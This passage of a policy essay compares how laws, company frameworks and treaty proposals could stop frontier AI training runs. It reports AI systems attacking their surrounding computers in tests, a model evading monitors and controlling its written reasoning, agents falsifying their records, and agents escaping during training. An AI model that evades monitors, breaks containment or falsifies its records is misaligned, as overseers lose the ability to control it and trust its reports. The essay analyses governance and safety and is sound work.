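The evidence about Astra's safeguards is mixed. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether models would attack the surrounding computers instead of doing their work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to. Containment during the next training run relies partly on those monitors.

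OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring surprises. 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. Someone from another team writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

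This would be a fairly demanding restriction on training. Its weakness is that every veto belongs to an executive of the company that wants the model. An executive might still use a veto, but an official deciding whether to rely on this restriction would want to know whether any executive has ever done so.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are sensible for a single company, but if every company had the same exception, the least careful one could gradually lower the standard for all.

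### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic once made a similar promise in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports conditions for halting development in other companies' early policies too.

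Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the work, explains that the old version had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", an image Sunstein also uses for regulators who expect to give in later. The policy was never strictly binding, because Anthropic could revise it at any time and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Still, a company that has to withdraw a public promise before training a model will face questions that a company without one can avoid.

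Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July, as the current policy. Its main parts are recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review. The risk reports cover unreleased models such as Model 2 and describe the review Anthropic carries out before internal use. They give outsiders a better view of internal models than most laws do, but publishing a risk doesn't stop a training run. Anthropic can pause training voluntarily, as it did with its riskier environments in 2026. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy.

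The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* mainly restricts release. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company reviews a safety case before making it generally available. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires a review before large-scale internal use. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, internal councils approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The councils could presumably choose to stop a training run.

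### Models that nobody plans to release

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale, so a rule covering only publicly available models would have applied to about one in twenty of the attacking agents.

| Rule | What can stop a training run | What can stop a release | Does it cover a model never meant for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A signatory's promise | The same promise, or the Commission | Mostly not |
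| California's SB 53 | Only promises in the company's own framework | Only promises in the company's own framework | Yes, but mainly through disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No official veto | No official veto | Yes, but mainly through disclosure |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Perhaps an order after an incident | An order after an incident | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's policies | A Critical rating, or an executive's veto | Inadequate safeguards at High or Critical | Yes, especially at Critical |
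| Anthropic's policy | A decision by the company | A decision by the company | Yes, in risk reports and internal reviews |
| Google DeepMind's policy | A decision by its councils | A failed safety review | For large-scale internal use in AI research |

Even rules that cover an internal model can fail to cover what it does. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of the July agents falsified parts of their records during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception, so that provision might have applied, but only after the attack.

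The safeguards OpenAI now requires for Astra would have been more useful, because OpenAI applies them to training and testing whether or not it plans to sell the model. If Larkfield had adopted only the rules in force in the summer of 2026, Heron could have gone through training and testing, and no outsider would have had the authority to stop it.

### Precaution by name and precaution in effect

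Few of these rules mention precaution. The main exception is the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists don't yet have enough data to assess fully. Under the chapter, companies should consider where research and adoption are heading, rather than judge a risk only by what today's models can do. This explicit use of precaution covers development, even though most of the AI Act's own requirements apply only once a model is on the market.

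OpenAI gets a similar effect without using the name. It paused work on Astra because it couldn't rule out a Critical capability, weeks before it confirmed one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when the evidence is unclear. The *Preparedness Framework* comes close to the plausible-mechanism formula. It tracks a danger only if someone can identify a causal path to severe harm that would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

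The documents set very different thresholds for how bad the harm has to be. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Both thresholds are far below the many millions of people in Hartzell-Nichols's principle. A company could reasonably decide that a training run endangered 60 people, which would matter under California's definition, without concluding that the run met the test for halting development.

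SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have little precautionary effect on training. They require companies to think about uncertain dangers and write down their conclusions, which may make some companies more careful. But a company that concludes a training run is risky, and honestly publishes that conclusion, can usually continue it.

### Proposals to stop the training run

People who want to restrict training directly have mostly worked outside legislatures. In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted developers and independent experts to use that time to agree on shared safety rules. The pause, which no leading company adopted, would have left existing models in use.

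The letter said that powerful systems should be developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. This standard puts the burden of proof on developers and isn't limited to catastrophe, so it's closer to the Wingspread statement than to a catastrophe-focused precautionary principle.

The institute's narrower but stronger October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban would cover development itself, however carefully the developer stored the result. But the statement gives no technical definition of superintelligence that an inspector could apply in January. Larkfield could sincerely support the statement and still train Heron, on the grounds that Heron wouldn't be superintelligent.

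A month later, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty with numerical limits on training. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit of 10^23, to stop companies from avoiding the ban by doing most of their training through reinforcement learning. Heron, at 10^27 operations, would use a thousand times the main limit. A model like GPT-3 could still be trained, with monitoring.

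The draft deliberately sets its limit well below the point where anyone expects a catastrophe. Barnett, one of its co-authors, gives the main reasons for acting before a dangerous model exists: such a model would need far fewer chips to run than to train, and no government could be sure that another had deleted every copy. If a treaty imposed limits only after a dangerous test result, governments would have to trust each other to delete the model.

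Such a treaty would forbid many harmless models, and it would weaken over time. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could build a model as capable as Heron within the limit after a little over six years. At the fast estimate, a factor of 60 each year, this would take about 20 months. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as large training runs.

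In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show at each limit that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. Altman and Brockman did not specify the exact threshold.

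To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gives to each word or piece of a word that actually comes next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Companies can track perplexity during pretraining, so it could trigger a pause long before there is a finished model to test.

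Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems especially important because models start to act during reinforcement learning, and it was during this stage that OpenAI's agents first got out. A limit that shifted effort there could make training more dangerous without any change in measured perplexity.

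In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) raises a more basic objection to waiting for each limit. He criticises plans under which companies stop only when auditors find a safety case unconvincing, comparing them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. He also thinks nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to say yes.

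Westover's first objection is mainly to gates before deployment, so it applies less to OpenAI's gates during training, especially if companies set them early. His second objection applies to both kinds of gate. If nobody can write a convincing safety case for Heron, a reviewer will either refuse every run or approve them all, depending on how strict the reviewer is.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan avoid choosing between training and release by arguing that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies. Whether the law covers a company would depend on something like its annual spending on AI research, instead of the computing power used to train one model or how a customer uses it. They argue that measures of training computation go out of date, and that rules about uses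 burden ordinary businesses that know little about the model. Some of the risk also comes from how a developer runs its whole operation, including its security and what it does with unreleased models.

Westover's example of stolen research supports them, since a thief can learn a valuable technique from a company that has never built a dangerous model. The loophole in the AI Kill Switch Act supports them too. If the law covered Larkfield because of its size, Larkfield couldn't escape it by keeping Heron off the market. An inspector could also ask about the checkpoints, the sandboxes and the researchers' permissions in a single visit.

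This approach would miss a small group that stole Heron or trained a cheap copy of it, so some rules about models would still be necessary. It also settles only whom the law covers. Someone would still have to decide whether the inspector at Larkfield in January may stop the run.
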